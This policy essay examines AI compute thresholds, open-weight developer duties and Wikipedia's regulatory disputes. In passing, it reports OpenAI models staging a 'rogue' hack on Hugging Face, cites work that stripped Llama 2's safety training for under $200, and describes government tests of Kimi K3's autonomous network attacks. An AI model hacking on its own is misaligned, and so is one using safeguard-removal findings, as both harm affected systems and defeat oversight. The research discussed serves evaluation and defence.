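Training the larger Apertus model took 6.74 × 10^24 operations. By this calculation, a university with the same computing budget could match a model at today's American threshold in about 18 months, and in two years it would have more than twice the compute needed. The result depends a lot on the rate.

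| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until Apertus's compute is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | about 29 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 18 months |
| Tenfold | 10^25 | 10^24 | about 14 months |

The calculation assumes that the rate continues, and that it applies to dangerous abilities as well as to the general ones that benchmarks measure. It also assumes that a university can use the leading companies' methods, many of which are secret. Universities can adopt methods that are published, but the delay would put them behind the dates in the table.

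Small runs may also gain less from new methods. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) explains that some methods help only large training runs. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, a design that activates only part of a model at a time might be equivalent to having 1.1 times as much compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP, but four times as much at 10^25. Apertus is near the upper end of that range, so it would probably keep much of the gain, while a small laboratory would lose more. If new methods gave a university a threefold gain each year and the leaders a sixfold gain, the university would still need 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two years, about 1.6 times what Apertus used.

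These are reasons to expect the date to slip. But even at the threefold rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of nine in two years, so the old link between compute and ability still no longer holds.

### Keeping the threshold or lowering it

A threshold left at 10^26 will miss increasingly capable models. At the sixfold rate, a developer in December 2028 could match the abilities of a model at today's threshold with less than 3% of the compute that triggers any state duties.

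The alternative is to lower the threshold by the same factor each year. In the second year it would fall below the compute used to train the larger Apertus model. By the fourth year it would be 7.7 × 10^22 operations, below the 8.4 × 10^22 used for EleutherAI's small Comma model. Those models would be no more capable than before, but a university still using 2025 methods would come under the law because others had found better ones.

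Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what it is meant to catch. Legislators who want to watch the few leading companies may need to raise it as those companies use more compute. To catch any model that can help make a weapon, they have to lower it, because such a model takes less compute to train over time and the weapon gets no harder to make. California's definition leans towards the first aim. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page says the definition should cover developers "who are themselves at the frontier". A university that reproduced a two-year-old model would not be at the frontier, even if that model was dangerous.

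The number of models above each threshold is also growing. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models over the EU's 10^25 threshold by June 2025, and its projection for the American threshold, which Maldonado cites, rises steeply. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that some of these counts are too high, since they depend partly on outside estimates. If so, the burden on developers near the threshold is lighter than it appears, but more capable models also fall below it.

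### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights later that month. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it one of the largest open-weight models ever released. The parameter count is not enough to tell whether K3 is over the American line, because the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. If it used 100 billion parameters per token and trained on 40 trillion tokens, the formula would give 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well under the line. With 300 billion parameters and 60 trillion tokens, it would give 1.1 × 10^26, just over it.

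British and American testers could measure Kimi K3's abilities without settling that question. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes joint tests by the two governments' AI testing bodies. They gave the model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web code inside Chrome, and asked it to turn each into a working attack. They also let it attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into completely.

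| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score on the browser flaws | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target | 0 of 41 | | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 attempts | | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

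The testers concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. The simulated network was easier to attack than real ones because nobody was defending it and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers ran the US models with their outer safeguards switched off, so the comparison measures what each model can do and gives little indication of what an ordinary customer could get from the US models.

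In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz estimated that K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models, with a best guess of six, and judged that Moonshot had partly distilled it from them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 does better on general tests than on the hardest hacking tasks. A model can learn its teacher's answers to common questions more easily than a skill that rarely appears in those answers. If that is right, distillation weakens the link between compute and danger, but by less than the benchmark scores suggest.

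A lag of a few months still matters for a safety law. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that the UK institute found in a separate study that the gap between open and closed models was shrinking. The institute warned defenders that they had "a short window to prepare" before today's frontier hacking abilities become available without safeguards. In December 2026, the abilities that closed models had in July may be close to public release.

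K3 is poor evidence against sparing universities, though, because its maker is a well-funded company and no academic group has released anything near it. K3 does show that an open-weight model can have worrying abilities, and that testers can find them in about a week, however much compute went into the model.

### Testing abilities and counting money

Legislators could replace the compute threshold or add other tests to it. Each option misses something different.

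| What brings the duties | Can a developer know before training? | What it tends to miss | Whom it may cover needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Capable models made with efficient methods or distillation | Few developers now |
| A FLOP line lowered every year | Yes, if the schedule is public | Less than a fixed line | Universities using older methods |
| Over $1 billion a year spent on AI | Yes | Small teams that reproduce a leading model | Big spenders on harmless AI |
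| A dangerous ability found in tests | No | Abilities that the testers fail to bring out | Few, if testers compare with models already available |

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a spending test on the whole company, which accounts well for Kaplan's finding because it also counts the money spent on better algorithms. Anthropic's June plan would be slightly narrower, since it would apply only to companies that also have a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

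A spending threshold for a single model goes out of date as badly as a compute threshold. If training became six times more efficient each year, an ability that now takes a $178 million run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $30 million after one year and $5 million after two, even if chips got no cheaper. California's vetoed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*, would have set a lower threshold of $10 million for fine-tuning a model it already covered, with computing priced at the average market rate for cloud services. That pricing rule would work against a nonprofit with donated supercomputer time, because its computing would be priced the same as anyone else's.

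Capability tests try to measure the danger directly. Developers or regulators decide in advance which abilities would be unacceptable without strong safeguards, and then test for them. In one method, described in a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, novices carry out a simulation of the main steps in making a biological weapon, some with the model and some without. If 5 of 50 people succeed without it and 15 of 50 with it, the model has raised the success rate from 10% to 30%. A law could put duties on any developer whose model raised the rate by more than a set amount.

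The main objection is that nobody can run the test until the model exists. This is a serious problem for a large company, because its staff may use a dangerous model internally for months before any release, and thieves may steal the weights. If an academic group plans to publish its weights, most of the possible harm would come after publication, so a test between training and release is early enough to prevent it. The trigger could therefore work fairly well for a university even if it works badly for Anthropic.

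The tests are weaker than the legislation would need. When Open Philanthropy invited research proposals, it warned that capability evaluations were not on track for the role that governments and companies expected them to play. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong essay, argues that the strongest models now do so well on existing tests that a developer can no longer use the results to show what a model cannot do. The simulated network has nearly reached that point, as the best models complete an average of 28.5 of its 32 steps.

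Saturated tests are mainly a problem for the most capable models. A near-perfect score doesn't show how much more a model can do, but testers can still compare a university's model with open models already available. A low score is reassuring only if testers gave the model plenty of computing for each attempt. K3 had up to 100 million tokens for each network attack, and testers who allowed only 1 million could have judged it harmless.

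The two kinds of trigger can work together. Developers above a low compute threshold would run a short set of tests, and the results would determine who has the expensive duties. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, also combines size with ability. It lists several measures of size, including $500 million in yearly AI research spending, 10^26 FLOP and 500 AI staff, and adds a separate condition that the organisation's systems have frontier capabilities. A large company with weak models would therefore be exempt, but a small team with a dangerous model could be too, because the initiative does not treat ability as a substitute for size.

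A law that covers the right developers may still not cover the harm they cause. OpenAI is far above every size threshold, yet SB 53 did not cover its models' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the bill's author, Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed.

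California's officials have since moved away from size. In November 2026 they recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, deployment and the stages between, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Governor Newsom had recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent bodies to assess AI models, so the state will have testers. The announcement uses "all AI companies" in one place and "all AI developers" in another. If the Apertus team and EleutherAI offered their models in California, both would have new duties under the second phrase but might have none under the first.

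## Duties that an open or volunteer project cannot perform

California's officials have recommended baseline standards for every AI company, and perhaps for every developer. A small developer could meet some such standards with enough funding, but not those that assume control it does not have. Wikipedia has faced both problems. The EU's Digital Services Act has mostly required it to spend money and staff time, while the UK's Online Safety Act exposed it to a possible duty that conflicts with the way volunteers write its articles.

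### Wikipedia under the Digital Services Act

The European Commission put Wikipedia in the Act's top tier in April 2023 because of the size of its audience, and its duties began that August. It is the only platform in the tier run by a nonprofit and governed by volunteers, according to *Policies and risk mitigation measures on election disinformation by Wikipedia*, a study by a Dutch and Spanish research project. More than 265,000 volunteers write the articles and set the editorial rules. The Wikimedia Foundation supplies the servers, software and legal support.

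Some of the top tier's duties require almost nothing of Wikipedia, which has no advertisements to archive and shows every reader the same page. But the Wikimedia Foundation must still assess each year how Wikipedia could harm society. Its register of risks and the measures it takes against them lists disinformation and harassment as immediate priorities. The foundation must also pay for an independent audit every year and report on how it will act on the auditors' recommendations.

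The first audit, by Holistic AI, found that Wikipedia met its obligations apart from some minor faults. *Responsibilities and liabilities as a "Very Large Online Platform"* (Bri, HaeB and colleagues, 2024) reports that the main fault was that the foundation had not provided its terms of use in the official languages of eight member states, including Italy and Poland. The auditors wanted the foundation to control the translations itself, because volunteers might change the meaning by accident. They also recommended separate terms for the EU, without references to American law. The foundation replied that it would make its single set of terms less centred on the United States. It could fix all of these problems by paying staff or translators.

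The foundation published the audit with its response. Two commercial platforms that joined the tier in 2024, Temu and XNXX, had not published theirs by December 2025, according to KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark*.

The European Commission must also charge each platform in the tier a yearly fee to cover the cost of supervision, which the Act caps at 0.05% of the provider's worldwide net income in the previous year. The foundation raised $170.5 million in the year to mid-2024, so even if every donated dollar counted as net income, the fee could not exceed about $85,000. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fees charged to Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam and Eurecat, a Catalan technology centre, want the Commission to keep basing the fee on ability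 to pay and to mention nonprofits explicitly, according to DEM-Debate's *How the Wikipedia model can help improve platform regulation* (2026).

The larger expense is staff time. In *Wikipedia and the Digital Services Act*, Rogers, one of the foundation's lawyers, wrote after the first year that compliance probably takes a larger share of the foundation's resources than of any other top-tier platform's. He gave no figure. For illustration, a compliance bill of $1 million would be 0.6% of what the foundation raised that year. Meta's 2024 revenue was almost a thousand times the foundation's fundraising.

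Rogers still called the Act a solid blueprint for other democracies and praised its respect for Wikipedia's volunteers. The Act requires platforms to reduce the risks they find but leaves them considerable freedom in how, so the foundation can rely on volunteers who patrol recent edits. He also complained that several people had used claims of illegal content to try to remove legitimate information, and that the foundation might have to repeat nearly the same risk assessment for every country that passes a similar law.

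The DEM-Debate researchers think the yearly assessment and audit may be disproportionate for a low-risk site. They also ask the Commission to clarify how responsibility is divided between a provider and a community of volunteers. The same question would arise for EleutherAI.

### The Category 1 thresholds

In the UK, the foundation worried most about Category 1. Under the rules in force since February 2025, which follow Ofcom's advice, a service qualifies if it has a content recommender and more than 34 million monthly UK users, or more than 7 million if users can also forward or share posts. Ofcom expected 12 to 16 services to meet these conditions. But the rules define a recommender very broadly, as a system whose algorithms affect how users come across other users' content.

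About 26 million people in the UK visit Wikipedia each month, according to *Wikimedia v Secretary of State*, the High Court judgment on the foundation's challenge (Johnson, 2025). That is almost four times the lower threshold, so whether the rules covered Wikipedia depended on its features. One of these, the New Pages Feed, lists newly created articles, predicts their quality and labels those without sources. Volunteer reviewers use it to find bad articles, and most readers never see it. Read literally, the definition of a recommender could include the feed, because its algorithms affect how some users come across articles. Tools that make short links or produce citations could similarly count as ways to share content.

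In 2024 officials considered excluding charities, services without paid advertising, or recommenders that are not integral to a service. They advised against all three because they feared creating loopholes and because Ofcom had no clear power to do more research until the first rules were in force. Baroness Jones, the minister, "reluctantly" agreed. The House of Lords later voted by 86 to 55 to regret the rules, according to Lucy Crompton-Reid of the charity Wikimedia UK, but such a vote does not bind the government.

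### Why identity checks clash with volunteer editing

A Category 1 service must offer adults in the UK the option to verify their identity. Part 4 of the Act, *Other duties of providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services* (2023), extends this to people who already have accounts. The service must also let adults filter out unverified users. The provider must build both features, although users can ignore them. Many of the Act's duties require only proportionate measures, but the filter duty's wording has no such limit.

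A filter that hides anonymous users' contributions is fairly simple on a social network, because everyone else's posts remain readable. A Wikipedia article cannot be divided this way. Volunteers have edited the article on Queen Elizabeth II more than 18,000 times, and 11 of them contributed to its first sentence. If the filter removed the anonymous editors' words, readers would see fragments.

Johnson suggested a way around this. Someone who turned the filter on could see only those pages where every editor of the current text had verified their identity. He thought this might not be unduly difficult to build, and accepted that such a reader would see only a small part of Wikipedia. How small depends on how many editors verify. If a share p of editors do so, and a page has n editors who each decide independently, the chance that the page stays visible is

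pⁿ.

The chance that all 11 editors of a page have verified is about 31% if nine in ten editors verify, and 0.05% if half do. Heavily edited articles, including many of those people most want to read, would disappear first.

The filter must also prevent unverified users from interacting with anything written by the person who turns it on, which on Wikipedia includes correcting that person's text. PPC Land's *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 status but stays on Ofcom watch list* (2026) reports the foundation's argument that a malicious user could verify their identity, turn on the filter and stop anonymous volunteers from undoing the damage. Johnson acknowledged that his suggestion did not address this part of the duty.

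Many volunteers have good reasons to stay anonymous. The foundation's fellow claimant, whom the court called BLN, has made almost 140,000 edits and is one of 847 administrators, who can block users and delete pages. BLN gave evidence of threats on websites that target administrators. Editors who verified would have to trust the foundation to protect their details from hacks and leaks. Those who refused could be unable to do some of their work. The Act only requires a service to offer verification to adults in the UK, but a British reader's filter would also hide the work of an unverified editor in Brazil. Bradley-Schmieg, the foundation's lawyer, therefore describes the duty as restricting users worldwide.

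The foundation said that it would have to consider avoiding Category 1, either by turning away about three-quarters of its UK visitors or by removing useful features. It would have needed money for new software and staff to build an identity system, but even a large grant would not have made anonymous editing compatible with the filter.

There was little evidence that Wikipedia needed the extra duties. A study cited in the judgment found that volunteers removed text that broke its rules in a median time of 61 seconds. In 2024 the Wikimedia Foundation received 664 takedown requests across all its projects and had to comply with four. TikTok received 375,899 reports of illegal content that year and took down 63,723 items. The comparison is rough, because TikTok carries far more posts and Wikipedia's volunteers delete much bad material before anybody complains. But it supports the foundation's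 argument to Ofcom that a small operator can have a large capacity for moderation if its users supply it. Rules that push the operator to intervene itself could weaken that capacity.

### The High Court judgment

The foundation and BLN asked the High Court to strike down the rules on four grounds. Claimants in such cases need the court's permission to argue each ground. Johnson gave permission for two grounds but dismissed both, and refused permission for the other two.

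The claimants argued that the minister had not properly considered how a service's features affect the spread of content, and had assumed that recommenders are always central to a service and push posts to a wide audience. Johnson accepted that this might well be untrue of the New Pages Feed. But he read the Act as requiring a general assessment across a vast number of services, and the minister had made one.

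They also argued that the rules were irrational because they covered services with no real risk of content going viral. Johnson agreed that the criteria were imperfect, but ministers had known this, and nobody had offered a detailed alternative that was better. He accepted that bright-line rules usually belong in fields with huge numbers of decisions, such as welfare benefits, whereas Category 1 would contain fewer than 20 services. But Parliament, which could have let Ofcom choose them one by one, had chosen general thresholds.

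The human rights ground failed because only a victim of a breach, or in rare cases a likely victim, can bring such a claim. The foundation told the court that Wikipedia was likely to be in Category 1, but it had told Ofcom that Wikipedia was not. Neither side asked the judge to decide which was right, so the claimants could not show that the rules affected them. Johnson found their evidence powerful and said that the filter "runs completely counter to Wikipedia's operating model". But he thought that Ofcom's code of practice, which did not yet exist, might soften the duty enough to avoid a breach.

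The last ground was that the rules discriminated by treating a charity the same as Meta or X. Johnson refused permission for the same reason, and because he found nothing in the Act that limited it to profit-making companies. He noted that a charity without advertisements has no fraudulent ones, but can influence public debate as much as a company can. An AI developer that asked for different treatment because it is a nonprofit could expect a similar answer.

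The judgment ended with a warning that ministers and Ofcom did not have "a green light" to seriously impede Wikipedia. They would have to justify doing so as a proportionate limit on free expression. The foundation could challenge a decision by Ofcom to put Wikipedia in Category 1. If that decision was lawful but stopped Wikipedia from operating, the minister might have to amend the rules or exempt a class of services, and the courts could review a refusal to do either. The foundation did not appeal.

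Johnson also described several ways Ofcom might read the rules to exclude Wikipedia. It might not count volunteer moderators as "users" while they are moderating. It might count a recommender only if it recommends content to users in general, and a sharing tool only if it is open to more than a small group of users.

### The register of July 2026

Ofcom's *Register of categorised services*, published on 10 July 2026, puts 11 services in Category 1. Wikipedia is on a separate list of emerging Category 1 services, along with Threads, iMessage and Messenger. Services on the emerging list have no extra duties. Ofcom placed Wikipedia there because it has at least 25.5 million monthly UK users, which is 75% of the higher Category 1 threshold.

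Ofcom has published no explanation of how it reached its decision on Wikipedia. It sent its full assessments only to the providers, and Bradley-Schmieg calls the reading of the law "novel" without describing it. In August 2026, Ofcom refused a Freedom of Information Act request for its correspondence about Google Maps and Amazon because finding it would take more than 18 hours (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026).

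With about 26 million users, Wikipedia would be in Category 1 if it had both a recommender and a sharing tool. Its absence from that category on the register means Ofcom must have decided that it lacks at least one of them. If it lacks only the sharing tool, it would enter Category 1 on passing 34 million users, which is growth of about 31%, but if it has no recommender, growth alone would never bring it in. A volunteer project that wanted to copy Wikipedia's position could not tell from the register which feature to avoid.

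No service has to offer the filter yet. In *Giving users more choice, control and trust in their online experience* (2026), Ofcom proposed a code that includes it and took comments until 2 October. According to *OSA categorisation*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, Ofcom has promised final versions by mid-2027 at the latest. Until the code is final, nobody can know whether it would have softened the duty in the way Johnson hoped.

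### California's SB 1047

AI developers had a similar dispute in 2024 over SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a covered model before they started training it. An early version defined this to include all copies of the model and all models derived from it. Open-source developers, who cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded, called the requirement a kill switch. That June, the bill's author, Scott Wiener, amended it so that a shutdown applied only to models and derivatives that the developer controls.

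That amendment removed the impossible duty, but developers remained responsible for what others did with their models. The bill forbade a developer to release a covered model if it or a derivative posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, and required the developer to take reasonable care to prevent such harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure.

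Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* that August that developers cannot foresee every use of a model and would respond by holding back. She expected universities to suffer most, because their researchers and students depend on models that companies publish. The bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP was far above the compute used to train any university's model, and above the roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used for Llama 3.1, the largest open model Meta released that summer. The academic objection therefore mainly concerned losing access to later, larger models.

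Supporters of the bill, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, replied that it required little of leading companies beyond what they had already promised to do voluntarily. A standard of reasonable care requires a developer to act as a careful developer would, not to guarantee that nobody will misuse the model. A developer could meet this standard before release by testing whether altered copies of the model were dangerous.

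The legislature then had to decide when a modified model becomes the modifier's responsibility. The final text made modifiers responsible only if their fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise the result was a derivative, and the original developer stayed responsible for it. A start-up that spent $5 million fine-tuning a covered open model would have had no duties as a developer, but the company that published the weights would have had to consider, before release, what people with $5 million might do to them. The amendment protected students and small firms by leaving that burden with the publisher. Other amendments in August replaced a promise of "reasonable assurance" with reasonable care and removed perjury charges for false statements to the state.

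Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He warned of the danger from smaller models and objected that the bill ignored whether people were using a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards even to basic functions if a large system performed them. His reasons did not include the effect on open weights. SB 53, which he signed a year later, imposes neither a shutdown duty nor responsibility for derivatives.

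### Three groups of AI duties

Current AI laws impose three kinds of duties on developers that publish their weights. The table does not show how large a developer must be for each duty to apply.

| Can an open developer meet it? | Duty | Where it applies | How an open developer would meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Documentation and transparency reports | EU, California, New York, Illinois | Publish them with the model |
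| Yes | Testing for dangerous abilities before release | EU upper tier; the safety frameworks of large developers in the three states | Test the model and altered copies of it |
| Yes | Protecting the weights from theft | The same developers | Guard them until publication, when the duty has no further purpose |
| Yes, in a different way | Reporting serious incidents | EU upper tier and the three states | Report what other people tell it or what becomes public |
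| Not after release | Monitoring how people use the model | EU upper tier, in part | Watch public sources, since it has no records of private use |
| Not after release | Recalling the model | EU, if the Commission asks | Remove its own download page and warn users |

Incident reporting suits open developers if the deadline runs from the day they discover the incident. California's deadline does, so a nonprofit need not search for misuse it cannot see. It can still make discovery more likely by publishing an address for reports and watching the sites where people share modified copies. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is also flexible about monitoring. Its list of suitable methods includes incident forms, rewards for people who find faults, checks of public forums and code, and logs of what users type. An open developer can use every method on the list except the logs.

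Recall is the clearest case of a duty that an open developer cannot perform. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Under the Act, withdrawal means keeping a product from reaching the market, and recall means getting it back from people who have it or disabling it. The Apertus team could do much of what withdrawal requires by deleting its files and asking the sites that host copies to do the same, but it could do almost nothing to recover or disable copies that people already have. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with such a request. Fines must be proportionate, so the Commission would be unlikely to punish a university for failing to do the impossible, but Article 93 makes no exception for open weights.

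Wikipedia's experience suggests that regulators will often find a way around a duty that does not fit a project. Ofcom interpreted the rules in a way that excluded Wikipedia, and Johnson proposed a filter that might have satisfied part of the Act. Both came after years of argument by a charity with its own lawyers. EleutherAI, with 15 staff, would find it harder to sustain such a long dispute.

### What a developer can do before release

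An open developer that cannot act after release can only take more precautions beforehand. The usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse harmful requests, but this works badly once people have the weights. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) undid the safety training of the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

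#### Filtering the training data

A developer can instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and other bodies, tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and some on text from which automated filters had removed material useful for biological weapons. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing for training. The filtered models did much worse than the others on questions about biological threats, and about as well on unrelated subjects.

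The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on biological threat material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards had withstood. The computing for an attack of that size is

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^6) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP.

Training the model on 300 million tokens would cost about $22, assuming the speed of the machines that trained Apertus and a price of two dollars per processor hour. The cost is low because the model is small. Most attackers would find it much harder to identify and collect that much relevant text than to pay for the computing. The experiment shows that filtering makes an attack harder, but not that a well-equipped group would fail.

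Filtering has other limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. Filtering also works best on knowledge that a developer can separate from the rest. Much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming knowledge, and removing it would ruin the model for honest programmers. Developers also have to filter before training, so the method doesn't help with a model that already exists.

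Researchers have also tried to make finished models resist tampering. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported that models trained against simulated attackers kept their safeguards through hundreds of steps or more of hostile fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) re-examined this method and another, and found that small changes to the attack, sometimes only a different random starting point, could defeat the protection. A regulator that accepted a developer's own attack results as proof could easily be misled.

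#### Attacking the model first

A developer can also test how dangerous an attacker could make its model. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it (Wallace et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve security puzzles in a programming environment.

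The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" level of risk in both fields. It might have added slightly to the biological abilities available from existing open models but did not greatly advance them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

This is close to the test that SB 1047 would have encouraged, and it answers the question that matters for an open release, but it has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI used its own training systems and specialists, which few universities have, so a small developer would need a public body to run the attack. Second, the result describes what skilled attackers could do in August 2025. Fine-tuning methods and the tools that people connect to models have improved since, while the published weights have not changed. A developer could allow for this by requiring a wide margin between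 the altered model's score and the level it considers dangerous, though nobody has established how wide the margin should be.

#### Releasing in stages

OpenAI tried a staged release with GPT-2 in 2019. It published the smallest version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model of 1.5 billion parameters in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two Brown University graduates had already published a replica of similar size in August. The stages gave researchers time to study the smaller versions, but the delay protected the public only until someone else released a comparable model.

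Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, made a newer case for staged release in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). A developer can first offer the complete model over the internet and publish the weights later, which OpenAI did not do in 2019. While the model runs only on the developer's machines, the developer can perform the duties that become impossible once the weights are public, and use what it learns to decide whether to publish them.

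Hosting a model for several months before releasing its weights costs money, which a company may earn back from customers but a volunteer project would not. A university could ask a national computing centre to host its model, or give a few dozen outside researchers early access, though a small group will find fewer faults than the public would. People who intend serious harm may also wait for the weights, knowing that the developer can watch them until then. Hosting is therefore better at revealing accidents and common abuse than at revealing what a patient attacker would do with a copy of the model.

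## How exemptions and thresholds fail over time

A university that starts planning a model now may not publish it for two years, so it needs to know that its exemption will still protect it then. Some exemptions protect almost nobody once regulators interpret them. Companies may also try to use an exemption meant for others, and the rules written to stop them can shut out honest projects too. Thresholds can also become outdated because technology changes faster than statutes.

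### An exemption that covered almost nobody

The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, requires organisations to keep a record of what personal data they use, why, and who receives it. Article 30(5) exempts organisations with fewer than 250 staff, but they must still record any use of data that is likely to put people's rights at risk, is "not occasional", or involves sensitive information such as health or criminal records.

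The EU's national privacy regulators interpreted the exceptions in the Article 29 Working Party's 2018 *Position Paper on the derogations from the obligation to maintain records*. An activity is occasional only if the organisation does not do it regularly and it falls outside the organisation's ordinary business. Handling staff data is not occasional, so even the smallest employer must record it. A charity with three employees that trains language models would have to record its payroll and mailing list, but could leave out a one-off survey of workshop participants. The regulators thought keeping records was unlikely to be a heavy burden for many small organisations. The damage was therefore modest, but small organisations got very little from a clause that legislators had written for them.

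In May 2025 the European Commission proposed to fix the exemption by raising the limit from 250 to 750 staff and requiring records only for uses of data likely to result in a high risk to people. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 01/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Board, which includes the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor accepted that the old exemption had typically not helped organisations with only a few employees, even though these were well under the old limit. They also thought that removing the exceptions for regular use and sensitive data might matter more than raising the limit.

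Parliament and the member states then raised the limit again, to 1,000 staff with a turnover of up to €200 million or a balance sheet of up to €172 million. Parliament approved the package containing the change in late November 2026, with 572 to 627 votes for each of its four texts, according to První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026). European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) notes that the Council, which represents the member states, must still formally adopt it. The old rule therefore still applied in early December 2026, more than eight years after regulators had explained how little it covered.

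The new rule may also achieve little. In *A view from Brussels*, written for an association of privacy professionals, Roccia expects it to change "barely anything". Organisations must still work out whether their use of data is high-risk. Those that have to appoint a data protection officer must usually keep records anyway, and public authorities get no relief, which could exclude many public universities. The reform would help the charity with three employees more than Roccia suggests, because the charity would no longer have to document its payroll data. But its training text may contain sensitive details about a great many people, and regulators treat large-scale use of sensitive data as a sign of high risk, so it would probably still have to document the data that takes the most work.

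The EU AI Act's research exemption has a similar weakness, because it ends when a university publishes its model. Drafters could find such gaps by listing what an exempt organisation does in a typical month and checking each activity against the exceptions.

### How firms respond to a threshold

French labour law provides the best-known evidence that firms change their behaviour to stay below a threshold. A firm that reaches 50 employees takes on extra duties, such as setting up a works council and a health and safety committee. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but they found more firms than expected just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50.

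The three economists estimated from the size of this distortion that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. Some firms stayed small to avoid the duties, and others grew but hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. The economists put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to offset the cost. Researchers at the Institut des politiques publiques in Paris argued in 2022 that many firms near the threshold had simply under-reported their staff. If so, the loss to the economy is smaller, but the threshold depends on inspectors to check staff counts.

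AI companies have less reason to stay below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Compliance costing $333,000 would add about 0.2% to the cost of a $178 million training run. A law that let the government delay a release for months would give companies a much stronger reason to train smaller models. There is no comparable study of AI developers, and with only five to ten American firms at the frontier, a cluster just below the threshold would be hard to detect. Anthropic attributes the lower compute of its models below the threshold mainly to better algorithms, so those models are not evidence of avoidance.

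Small developers may respond more strongly to thresholds. A university that could afford a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP might stop at 9.9 × 10^24 to avoid the EU's upper tier. The public would get a weaker open model, and would be no safer if the larger one had posed no danger.

### Borrowing an exempt status

Some companies describe a model as open while keeping control over who may use it. Meta calls its Llama models open source, but the licence requires companies that had more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's open-source exemption rule out conditions of this kind. This restriction does not burden honest developers, because they can choose a standard licence such as Apache 2.0.

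The European Commission also withholds the exemption from models that the developer monetises. Without this condition, a company could publish weights to avoid the paperwork and then charge for the support that customers need to use them. But the condition could also exclude a consortium with a commercial partner. Suppose three universities publish a model for free, and their partner, a telecoms company, sells hosted access to hospitals that lack the hardware to run it. The universities could lose the exemption if the partner counts as one of the model's providers, but would keep it if the partner counts as a company that merely downloaded the weights. A narrower test would remove the exemption only when a project gives paying customers a better model than it gives the public.

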